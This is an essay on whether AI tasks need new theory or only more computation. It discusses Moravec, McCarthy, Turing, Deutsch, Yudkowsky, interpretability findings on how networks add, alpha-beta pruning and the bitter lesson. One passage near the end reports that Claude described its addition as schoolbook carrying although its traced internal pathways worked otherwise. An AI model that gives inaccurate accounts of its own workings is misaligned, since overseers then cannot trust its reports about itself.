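# Does a Task Need a New Theory or Only More Computation? How to Tell the Two Claims Apart

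## The two claims and how they differ

People who say that a machine cannot do some task usually mean one of two things. The *missing-idea claim* is that nobody has the idea the task requires, so no known method would do it on any budget available by a stated date. The *resource claim* is that a known method would do the task if it had more computation, memory or data. A *method* here is a procedure specified well enough to run, whatever amount of computation it gets, and *computation* is the number of elementary operations that a machine carries out. A missing idea requires new research, whereas a lack of resources requires larger machines or more data.

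In May 1976 two researchers at Stanford disagreed about why computers were so poor at recognizing what was in a camera picture. Hans Moravec, a doctoral student who worked on robot vision, blamed the hardware. He argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that the machines were about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that current ideas would produce human-level vision "with even a billion times the present processing power".

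### Cost, budget and three cases

Let C(m, p) be the least computation with which method m reaches performance p. If m never reaches p, C(m, p) is infinite. For example, a chess program that looks only one move ahead will not beat a champion on any computer. Let the budget B(t) be the computation that someone could actually use on the task by date t. Let C\*(p) be the smallest C(m, p) among the methods known on the day of the claim. There are three possibilities.

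| Case | Condition | Missing-idea claim | Resource claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget | C\*(p) ≤ B(t) | False | True, and someone can pay |
| Over budget | B(t) < C\*(p) < ∞ | True | True, but nobody can pay by date t |
| No method | C\*(p) = ∞ | True | False |

In the over-budget case, both claims are true. A method that needs a thousand times the computation in the budget will not do the task by the stated date, but it would do the task with that much computation. People easily misdescribe this case because those who call for new ideas and those who call for more machines can each cite it as proof. The gap can close if the budget rises or if somebody finds a method that needs less computation. The saving from a newer method that achieves the same performance with less computation is called *algorithmic efficiency*.

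Moravec wrote in 1976 that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but that the machines of the time made them impractical, so researchers spent their time looking for solutions that needed less computation and might not exist. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) held instead that if computers need a lot of computation to do a task as well as people, their designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently. By that rule, IBM's Deep Blue counts as evidence of a missing idea even though it beat the world chess champion in 1997. McCarthy may well have been right that chess programs use computation in place of understanding. But this is an objection about efficiency, and it gives no reason to think the task was out of reach, since a known method had already done it on a budget IBM could afford.

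### What a verdict depends on

Any judgment about whether a task needs a new theory or only more computation depends on which methods count as known. McCarthy called the sentence about brute-force solutions "simply false", but Moravec (1978) kept it in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. They disagreed about the list of known methods before they disagreed about hardware. A generous list includes exhaustive search, which tries every possible answer until one passes. On that list, any task with a finite set of answers and a mechanical check needs a finite amount of computation, although that amount can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. On a strict list, which admits only programs that somebody has already run on a similar task, far more tasks have no known method.

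The date matters too, as chess shows. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs spend about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that its search was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). By his account, a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and would have needed about five weeks to do one second of Deep Blue's search. Champion-level chess by deep search therefore required more computation than most researchers had in 1980, but IBM could supply enough by 1997. The comparison overstates a little what the older methods could have done with more computation, because Moravec also credits "a handful of good ideas" and careful tuning.

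Researchers today mostly set the pass mark as a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The pass mark can also include a time limit. Moravec mentions vision programs of the 1990s that found objects in a cluttered bin in about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS, the same search would take about four seconds. The programs could find the part at the slower speed, but they were too slow to keep pace with an assembly line.

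### Four senses of "theory", several of "computation"

Someone who says that a task needs a new theory may mean that we lack an explanation of why certain steps lead to success, or that we lack an algorithm, which is only the steps. The physicist David Deutsch is asking for an explanation when he demands a philosophical breakthrough. It is possible to have an algorithm without an explanation, and Turing (1950) allowed for this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used a largely experimental method.

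The missing thing may also be a way of training. In *training*, a program adjusts its own internal settings to fit examples or rewards, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. A *language model* is trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Its builders can describe the training procedure in full and still be unable to explain how the finished model answers a given question.

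Some people who say a task needs a new theory mean new physics. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) describes critics who hold that universal computation lacks some physical, situational or supernatural principle of the human mind. If they are right, no algorithm can do the task with any finite amount of computation, including algorithms nobody has thought of yet. This is a much stronger claim than the missing-idea claim, which concerns only known methods, and it needs a different kind of support, such as a theorem on the limits of machines. By contrast, a missing explanation puts a task out of reach only if people cannot find a method without it.

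"Computation" is just as loose, because it can mean training a program or *inference*, the use of the trained program to produce answers. If training takes T operations and each answer takes I, then n answers take T + nI in total, and a project can have enough computation for training but not for inference, or the reverse. Moravec anticipated this separation in 1998. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps with a thousand times the power of a robot's own processor, to do the learning once, after which the maker would copy the result into every robot. His best-known figure is an estimate of the computation needed to match the human brain. He estimated that matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS and multiplied by 100,000, because the brain is about that much larger, to get 100 million MIPS. This estimate covers running such a system, not training it.

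A count of operations also doesn't distinguish serial from parallel work. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Moravec recalled a sabbatical in 1992 when he tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The program had to keep aligning two grids, so the processors lost their time passing messages, and he never got more than about 40 effective MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. When each step needs the result of the last, thousands of processors may be little faster than one.

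Memory is a separate limit from speed. A slow machine finishes late, but a machine with too little storage may not be able to hold the program at all. Data is another resource. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, and no processor could have supplied those recordings. The web page *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI* adds time to the list. A program can train for months without a break, but a robot gathers experience only as fast as the physical world allows, and a human childhood lasts twenty years.

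### How each claim can fail

A single success refutes a missing-idea claim if a known method reached the pass mark within the budget and by the date. Failures never quite prove the claim, because the programmers may have made mistakes, the run may have stopped short of the budget, or the people working on the task may not have known about a method familiar in another field. Turing made a similar point about the search for laws that govern human behaviour, writing that there are no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough." He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. Although the program followed a rule, he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict how it would answer new numbers. Failures are still evidence for a missing-idea claim, and that evidence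 gets stronger as people try more methods at larger budgets, but only a proof that covers a whole class of methods can show that success with them is impossible rather than unlikely.

A new method's success shows that the new idea was enough for the task, but not that it was necessary. To find out whether it was necessary, someone has to run the old method with the same amount of computation.

A resource claim has the opposite weakness. If its supporter names no budget, it cannot fail, because the supporter can always answer a disappointing result by saying that more computation is needed. Once the supporter names a method, an amount and a date, one properly conducted run can refute the claim. Turing's own forecast comes close to this standard. His test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He predicted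 that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. The forecast specifies a date, an amount of memory and a pass mark, but no method. It therefore depends on someone finding one, which makes it riskier than a pure resource claim.

### Turing on machines with little storage

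In the same paper, Turing discussed people who say "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love and doing something really new. He observed that people usually offer no support for these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were built for narrow purposes and useless for anything slightly different. He argued that many of these limitations are associated with the very small storage of most machines. In his view, the complaint that a machine's behaviour lacks variety is "just a way of saying" that its store is small. He added that, until recently, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

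So Turing took a verdict that sounds like a missing-idea claim and turned it into a claim about a resource, memory. His reply works well against anyone who generalizes from small machines to all machines, but it does not show that storage was the only thing lacking, and Turing did not think it was. The Manchester machine held about 165,000 binary digits, roughly a six-thousandth of what he thought a good player of the game would need. He considered a store of 10⁷ binary digits practicable with the techniques of 1950. He also thought that machines probably did not need to be faster, since parts of them already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was "mainly one of programming".

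Turing also estimated the programming work. At a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working for fifty years would write about 10⁹ digits, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker way, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. Turing believed that the hardware was nearly adequate but that the method did not yet exist, and he hoped that a way of training would supply it.

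### McCarthy against Moravec

For the rest of his career, McCarthy maintained that the obstacle was programming rather than computing power. He wrote in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, McCarthy used to joke that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec based his case in 1976 on an estimate of how much slower computers were than human vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies a thousand simple operations, such as sharpening or finding edges, to each million-point image, and handles ten images a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut the figure to 100,000 because a program need not apply every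 operation everywhere, but a second estimate, based on the number and firing rate of neurons, brought him back to about a million. He expected that in ten years a million dollars would buy the missing power.

McCarthy noticed that part of this claim could be tested immediately. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, for one picture. On the newer KL-10, they would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should be able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision if one existed. This is a strong reply, and it applies well beyond vision. A computer too slow to see in real time could still process one picture slowly, so anyone who says that a known method lacks only speed should be able to show it working slowly.

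Moravec has a partial answer. As he had noted, there might not have been enough memory for the large picture. More importantly, nobody gets a vision program right on the first run, and at two days a picture a researcher gets fewer than 200 attempts a year. He argues in the 1976 essay that with more power, people could compare rival schemes by experiment and improve them. This changes his claim, because if faster machines are needed to find the method as well as to run it, the method was not fully known.

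The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the million-fold increase in computing power. Moravec allowed in 2000 that a highly abstract program might show humanlike intelligence on existing computers, though devising it might take geniuses a lifetime or be beyond people altogether. They disagree about whether there are methods that need far less computation than the brain's, and how hard such methods are to find. McCarthy thought the brain was a poor guide to this, because evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. Moravec thought the hope of finding such methods was plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", where eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. Moravec has the stronger case on sensing, since McCarthy had said only that the computers of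 1976 could "perhaps" manage human-level vision.

The 1998 paper added a historical argument. AI programs had run at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, and when their computing power began to double yearly after 1990, machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the programs changed along with the machines, and Moravec describes nobody running the old programs on the new computers. By his account, programs that read printed text at 10 MIPS used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while those that came after computers reached 100 MIPS learned from examples.

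Moravec also revised his estimates. He recalled in 2004 that the power he thought necessary to match a brain had risen from 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, while his predicted date had slipped from the mid-1980s to about 2030. Grace (2015) records that in 2009 he still allowed another 20 or 30 years. In the 1998 peer commentary, Anders Sandberg got 10¹⁶ by counting signals between columns of brain cells. It is hard to hold anyone to a budget claim that can shift by a factor of ten thousand, but Moravec deserves credit for publishing figures that others could check.

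Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast the field progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers would speed up the field. Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to one per cent of the sites would have gained them about seven years, but the political row would probably have cost 90 per cent of the funding. Hanson also pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought processor speed limited progress there. Those researchers chose problems that they believed to be limited by how much a program knows, where faster hardware need not help. Moravec replied that most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him, he granted that if a few researchers received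 100 trillion operations a second overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

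## The argument that we cannot build what we do not understand

When McCarthy wrote that the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them, he assumed that somebody has to understand a task before a machine can do it. Many people who say that AI lacks an idea make the same assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The capability has a specific structure.
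2. Nobody can state that structure.
3. To build a machine with the capability, somebody must be able to state its structure.
4. Therefore more computation will not produce the capability.

Few people would reject the first premise, because almost all the programs a computer could run do nothing useful, and a larger computer only runs them faster. The second premise is true of general intelligence today, but more computation might help make it false. Moravec expected faster machines to let researchers find good methods by experiment. At best, the argument shows that more computation will not be enough until somebody works out the structure.

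Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states it this way: until we understand how humans create explanatory knowledge, "we cannot program that capacity". The word "program" suggests a person writing down the steps a machine will follow, but training can produce those steps without anyone writing them. If training counts as building, the argument's supporters would also have to show that nobody can specify a suitable training procedure, and our ignorance of how intelligence works does not show that.

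### Deutsch's version

David Deutsch gave the best-known version of the argument in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever brains do, and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, must be possible. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded in 2023, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that no company will reach AGI just by building a universal computer. Deutsch agreed. Such a machine would come without the knowledge of how to do anything in particular, and he thinks that once computers are large enough, the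 real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program.

According to Deutsch, an AGI program would have to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that nobody extracts a theory from data. Without Popper's account of knowledge, he argues, researchers cannot say what an AGI program is supposed to do, so he regards the whole problem as philosophical. He also points to the field's record, writing in 2012 that no one was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

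The field's record is weaker evidence than Deutsch claims. He treats game players, search engines and chatbots as unrelated to AGI, so no partial success can count as progress. If the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, the field will show no progress until it succeeds, whether that takes ten years or two hundred. Universality is also a problem for the third premise. It guarantees that a program could simulate a human brain in detail. Somebody with a complete scan and a big enough computer could run that program without any theory of explanation, so the only obstacles to this approach are a lack of data and computation.

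Humans can create explanations and, in Deutsch's view, apes cannot, so the instructions for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore concedes to people who expect AGI soon that, plausibly, "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. But the DNA differences only show how much evolution had to add to an ape's brain, whereas a programmer starts with an empty computer. A few genetic changes could also simply make a brain grow larger, so the small difference is compatible with a resource claim. Deutsch doubts that size is the answer. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he guesses that an ape's brain could hold a fully human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, since people never use all of their memory at once. He offers no evidence for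 this, and he thinks the experiment would be highly immoral.

### Deutsch on language models

In the same interview, Patel asked about a program that learns from financial history and makes its owner a trillion dollars. Deutsch answered that the value would lie in the owner's idea of how to search for trades. Patel replied that AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, began as an almost blank *neural network*, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, or weights. Deutsch allowed that a program might work out winning moves for itself in chess, but he did not think it could do the same in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone.

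Deutsch told Pinker that he would not want to lose ChatGPT but did not think it was creative. Pinker mentioned a poem about electrons on Deutsch's website and called it pretty creative. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He is right that novelty alone is too low a standard, but he did not explain in that reply what a program would have to do to meet a higher one.

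David Deutsch came closer to an answer in a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Altman described a future model, GPT-8, that solves quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravitation. In the version that Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes, the model can also tell the story of how it did so and why it chose the problem, although its answer still looks like ordinary language-model output. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He thinks we know that people are general intelligences from their stories, because human thinking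 consists mainly of choosing what to care about.

If GPT-8 passed this test and OpenAI's engineers had not discovered a theory of creativity along the way, they would have built a creative machine without being able to say what creativity consists of, and the third premise would be false. Deutsch said in 2023 that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon, but he has now accepted a test that could count against his argument, which many supporters of missing-idea claims never do.

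### Is general intelligence "theory limited"?

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, builds on Deutsch and Popper to argue that AGI is "fundamentally theory limited", whereas many researchers think they mainly need more data and larger models. He defines AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without bound. A pocket calculator does not qualify because, although it contains knowledge, it can only apply the functions its makers gave it. Thomas thinks language models are in the same position.

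Suppose we fix a model's design, its vocabulary and the greatest length of text that it can take in. Each setting θ of its weights gives one way of assigning probabilities to the next piece of text. All the possible settings Θ together give a family of such assignments:

H = {p_θ : θ ∈ Θ}

Training moves the model from one hypothesis in the family H to another, and extra inference computation only changes how the model draws answers from its current hypothesis. Neither adds hypotheses to H. Thomas concludes that no amount of training will reach the right hypothesis if it lies outside H.

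That conclusion follows, but we still need to know what lies outside H. A laptop also has a fixed design, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory, which is the principle Deutsch starts from. To make the argument work against language models, Thomas would have to name something that people can express but no setting of the weights can, and the comparison with a calculator does not supply an example.

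Thomas's second argument rests on a theorem. Suppose X and Y vary together. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or some third thing might cause both. All three arrangements can produce the same observations, but they differ about what happens to Y when someone intervenes to change X. A falling barometer accompanies storms, but pushing its needle down does not cause a storm. Any formula that uses only the observed frequencies has the same input in all three cases, so it must give the same answer in each. Thomas infers that a system cannot, in general, learn the effects of actions by observation alone.

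The theorem concerns what the data contain, so it would apply equally to a brilliant person who only watched. A learner can get some of the missing information by acting and seeing the results, or by reading reports of other people's experiments. To that extent the theorem supports a resource claim, about data, rather than a missing-idea claim. Thomas thinks better data would not be enough, because an AGI must also be able to invent new variables and mechanisms. He does not claim to have a theory of how it would do this, and presents his definitions and formal tools as material for whoever finds one.

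### "Artificial Addition"

Five years before Deutsch's essay, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case with a parable. *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines people who evolved the ability to count and add sheep but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators store a table of sums for numbers up to one hundred, which experts typed in by hand. Anyone who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message. Many philosophers argue that the machines only simulate addition, and the best experts think it will take at least a century to build one that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

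The calculators have no internal structure for numbers. They store "thirty-seven" only as a label, whereas a real processor stores a number as an ordered row of 32 binary digits and can add it to another column by column. Adding by columns avoids having to list every sum. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from zero to one hundred has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. A table for every pair of 32-digit binary numbers would need 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion, but the column method takes 32 short steps.

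Some people in the parable want to store more sums, or to build a machine that learns how numbers are related by watching sets of apples. Others want a machine that understands language, so that it can learn arithmetic from the Web. One speaker blames a lack of computing power and predicts success between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning on 27 April 2031. Others propose evolving an adder, scanning a human brain, or training neural networks that will add without their creators understanding how. Another argues from Gödel's theorem that the brain must add by quantum physics, much as the physicist Roger Penrose has seriously argued about mathematical understanding.

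Yudkowsky uses the parable to warn against believing statements that you could not work out again for yourself, because you are then like a calculator playing back sums it cannot generate. He also warns against working around a basic confusion that you need to resolve. Nobody in the parable tries to learn what makes numbers work. Yudkowsky thinks that people without the key insight cannot see the obstacles to their clever plans, so they gain nothing by pointing out that no one can prove the plans will fail.

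The parable is persuasive partly because its readers can already add, so they know there is a short rule that the characters have missed. Nobody knows whether there is such a rule for intelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), objected that some systems are a mass of details, and that to master them you have to master the details. Yudkowsky replied that whether a compact insight exists and whether anyone is likely to find it soon are separate questions. He is right, but the parable assumes that the answer to both is yes.

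### Evolution as a counterexample

The third premise is false if taken literally, and Yudkowsky accepts this in the follow-up. He lists five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence and says two of them would work given enough time and resources. One is to duplicate a human brain part by part. The other is to evolve an intelligence by artificial selection, although that might take a computer the size of the Moon and a simulation of a quintillion planets. Natural selection produced the human brain without understanding anything, and Thomas also grants that evolution creates knowledge, though not the explanatory kind.

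The dispute is then about how much computation blind search would need. If Yudkowsky's picture of artificial evolution is roughly right, the amount is finite but far more than anyone could supply. One commenter told him that he had exaggerated, because sexual reproduction speeds up the search by a factor that grows with the square root of the genome's length. Yudkowsky answered that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth and had not calculated it. Neither had a usable figure. Without one, a person who grants that blind search can work cannot say that more computation will not work, only that nobody has shown that enough of it is attainable.

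### Language models took one of the mocked routes

Training is also a counterexample, and it took far fewer resources than evolution. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a 2023 essay, lists three proposals that Yudkowsky mocked: storing enough facts, learning the network of relations between them, and picking up knowledge from the Web. Developers of large language models (LLMs) did something very similar with text from the internet, and the models became able to handle language and many other tasks. Ironically, as the essay notes, they were still not very good at calculation, and were notoriously weak at long multiplication.

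The essay also offers a reason why Yudkowsky's comparison of intelligence to arithmetic may fail. Language is not part of arithmetic, so learning to talk is a roundabout way of learning to add. But language and induction are both part of what we mean by intelligence, and people have written down much of what they know, including rules of good reasoning. Learning from text may therefore be a sensible route to intelligence. The essay suggests that the comparison would have been apt if intelligence had a simple core from which language and everything else follow, and it leaves open that intelligence may have one.

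The characters in the parable do not deserve full credit for the success, because "We need a machine that learns from the Web" does not say how the machine is to learn, as one of Yudkowsky's own characters complains. Still, the developers who found a method did so without first finding out what understanding a language consists of. This is strong evidence against the third premise for the things that everyone agrees language models can do, but much weaker evidence about anything they cannot do.

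### What researchers found inside networks that add

One of the parable's jokes has since come true. Researchers trained neural networks to add without knowing how the networks would do it. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside trained networks, then worked out how the networks add.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, with the same basic design as a language model, to do addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and failed on the rest, as a lookup table would. After many more passes through the same examples, it began to get the unseen sums right.

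The researchers examined the weights to see what had changed. For a handful of whole numbers k, the network was treating each input a as the angle 2πka/113. It worked with the sines and cosines of these angles, and combined them by identities from school trigonometry such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scored every possible answer c by adding terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which all reach their maximum when c is the correct sum. When the researchers removed these components, the network's performance collapsed.

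Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by combining two of these helices. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, another calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. The second pathway used a small memorised table of single-digit sums, so a lookup table was a useful part of a machine that can add.

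In each case the capability had a specific structure, as the first premise requires. But nobody wrote that structure into the network, and training produced it before anyone had described it there. In the experiment with modular addition, the network went from memorising to adding with more training but no new data or instructions. This is a very direct counterexample to the third premise. It is also a modest one, because people already knew how to add and could give the network as many correct answers as it needed, whereas nobody has a list of correct answers for quantum gravity.

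### How defenders of the argument reply

Defenders can reply that these successes still depended on ideas about learning. In the modular addition experiment, the researchers had included a penalty on large weights, and in their setup the switch from memorising to adding depended on it. Somebody also had to invent the network's design and the training procedure. This is Deutsch's answer to Patel again, with the credit going to the person who thought of how to search. It assigns credit fairly, but it reduces the third premise to the claim that a builder must be able to state a procedure that finds the structure. People can already state several such procedures. To restore the conclusion, defenders would need to show that none of them can find the structure of general intelligence with any amount of computation.

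Others reply that performance is not the capability they meant. Four academics at the University of California San Diego have argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived, as Erika Johnson reports for the university. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that they infer intelligence from behaviour alone. He argues that engineers built language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so using those signs to evaluate the models is circular. Salvaggio is right that a test provides weaker evidence once designers have built a system to pass it. But he describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, and if no behaviour can count as evidence of that state, no experiment could show that a machine has it or lacks it.

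The argument is more useful when it names a task, as Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind does in a paper described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He grants that language models can find patterns and carry out deductions, and that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that they cannot make the leap to those assumptions. AI models typically learn by correcting errors in their predictions, and Newton's physics had almost no errors to correct. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet. This reasoning overlooks another kind of error that Einstein could use. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which contradicts special relativity, and a reasoner can detect such a contradiction without new measurements.

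Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a similar "Einstein test" of whether a model could rediscover relativity from only the evidence that Einstein had. In *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, Albergotti (2026) answers "probably not" for today's models and writes of a "missing algorithmic piece". Even if that is right, we could not tell from a failure whether a person has to think of the missing piece first. Hassabis suggests that models may need to understand the physical world and that training them on images and sound could help, which would mean applying a broadly familiar method to new data.

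In his remaining reply, Yudkowsky compares AI researchers who lack insight to alchemists, who could not explain why a particular recipe should yield gold and so had no right to promise any. Similarly, someone who adds computation without understanding the result cannot say beforehand which abilities will appear, or whether the machine will be safe. This is a good reason for caution, though it does not show that the method will fail. The work on addition supports that caution. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the pathways they had traced did not work that way.

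## How far computation can stand in for ideas

People can sometimes make up for an idea they lack by spending more computation, and the amount they have to spend puts a price on the idea. Suppose an old method and a new one have costs C(old, p) and C(new, p) of reaching performance p. The price of the new idea at that level is:

C(old, p) / C(new, p)

If an idea reduces the computation needed for a result by a factor of 1,000, someone without the idea could get the same result with 1,000 times the computation. The claim that a task needs a missing idea implies that nobody can, by the stated date, get enough computation to do the task without it.

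### What alpha-beta pruning is worth

A simple chess program chooses a move by trying each of its own moves, then each of the opponent's replies, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move best for them. A typical position offers about 35 moves. To look 12 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, the program has to score 35¹² final positions, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, this would take about 535 years.

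*Alpha-beta pruning* finds an equally good move while scoring far fewer positions. Suppose the program is playing White. It has examined move A and found that White wins at least a pawn. It turns to move B and finds that the first reply it considers for Black wins White's queen for nothing. The program skips Black's other 34 replies to B, and everything that would follow from them, because they can only lower B's value and White already has something better in A. It makes the same cut throughout the search, for both players, using two limits that it updates as it searches. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to.

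The program saves the most work if it happens to examine the best move first in every position. To show that White can get at least a certain score, it then has to examine only one move at each of White's six turns, but all 35 replies at each of Black's six, which makes 35⁶ final positions. To show that Black can hold White to that score, it has to examine another 35⁶ with the roles reversed. The total is about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in about 18 seconds.

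At this depth, a search without pruning takes about 900 million times as much computation. To search this deeply in the same time, a programmer who didn't know about pruning would have to wait for computers to double in speed about 30 times, which would take 60 years if they doubled every two years.

No real program gets the whole saving, because it would have to try the best move first every time, and a program that could do that would not need to search. A program that tries moves in the worst possible order skips nothing and takes the full 535 years. Rules of thumb about chess, such as trying captures first, bring the time closer to 18 seconds. So knowledge of chess can make computation more productive as well as replace some of it.

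A Go player has about 250 possible moves in a position. A full search to the same depth would cover 6 × 10²⁸ final positions and take about 9 trillion years at Deep Blue's speed. Ideal pruning reduces this to 4.9 × 10¹⁴ positions and 28 days. Pruning therefore helps far more in Go than in chess, since it cuts the search by a factor of about 120 trillion. But to play a move every three minutes, the program would still need either a computer about 14,000 times faster or another idea.

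### McCarthy's rule and the bitter lesson

McCarthy held that heavy computation shows a lack of understanding. He observed that human players divide a position into parts, analyse each part separately and then work out how the parts interact. Chess programs consider the position as a whole, and he thought Deep Blue made up for this with many millions of times as much computation. He gave the same reason for Go programs still being very bad players in 2007. He complained that people had turned computer chess into a sport instead of using it for research.

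His rule leads to two predictions. Once programmers understand a task better, their programs should do it just as well with far less computation. If a task is too large for brute force, programs should stay weak at it until somebody works out the mechanism that people use.

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same chess match. He argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that general methods that can use increasing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. His other examples are Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in which methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

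Sutton's explanation is that computing power grows little over the length of a research project. If researchers treat the available computation as fixed, adding knowledge is almost the only way they can improve a program. The knowledge helps at first, but computers become much faster within a few years, and a program full of special rules may not be able to use the extra speed well. He therefore predicts that built-in knowledge will stop producing gains and even get in the way, and that breakthroughs will come from search and learning at a larger scale.

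Go is a good test because McCarthy and Sutton disagree about what earlier programs lacked. The programs that eventually mastered it combined search with learning from games against themselves, and nobody had to program them to divide a position into parts. McCarthy could reply that the networks may have learned to do something similar. But this case favors Sutton, because the designers did not have to understand how to do that first.

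But the bitter lesson is not a resource claim, because it favors ideas that are general and use additional computation well. Alpha-beta pruning and learning by self-play are both ideas of this kind. In Sutton's account of speech recognition, success required both cheap computation and the discovery of a good way to use it. He opposes building in the contents of minds, such as the ways people think about space or objects. As a reader of a 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib pointed out, calling for better learning algorithms does not refute the bitter lesson. Someone can fully accept the lesson and still believe that a given task needs an idea nobody has had.

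The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that people have moved their ingenuity to other parts of the work, not removed it. Image recognition had become the great success of learning, yet it relied on *convolutional* networks, whose designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks thinks making a network learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also design the networks and label the training images. He wants to count "the total cost of any solution", including human effort and electric power. By his figures, a self-driving car needs about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain needs 20.

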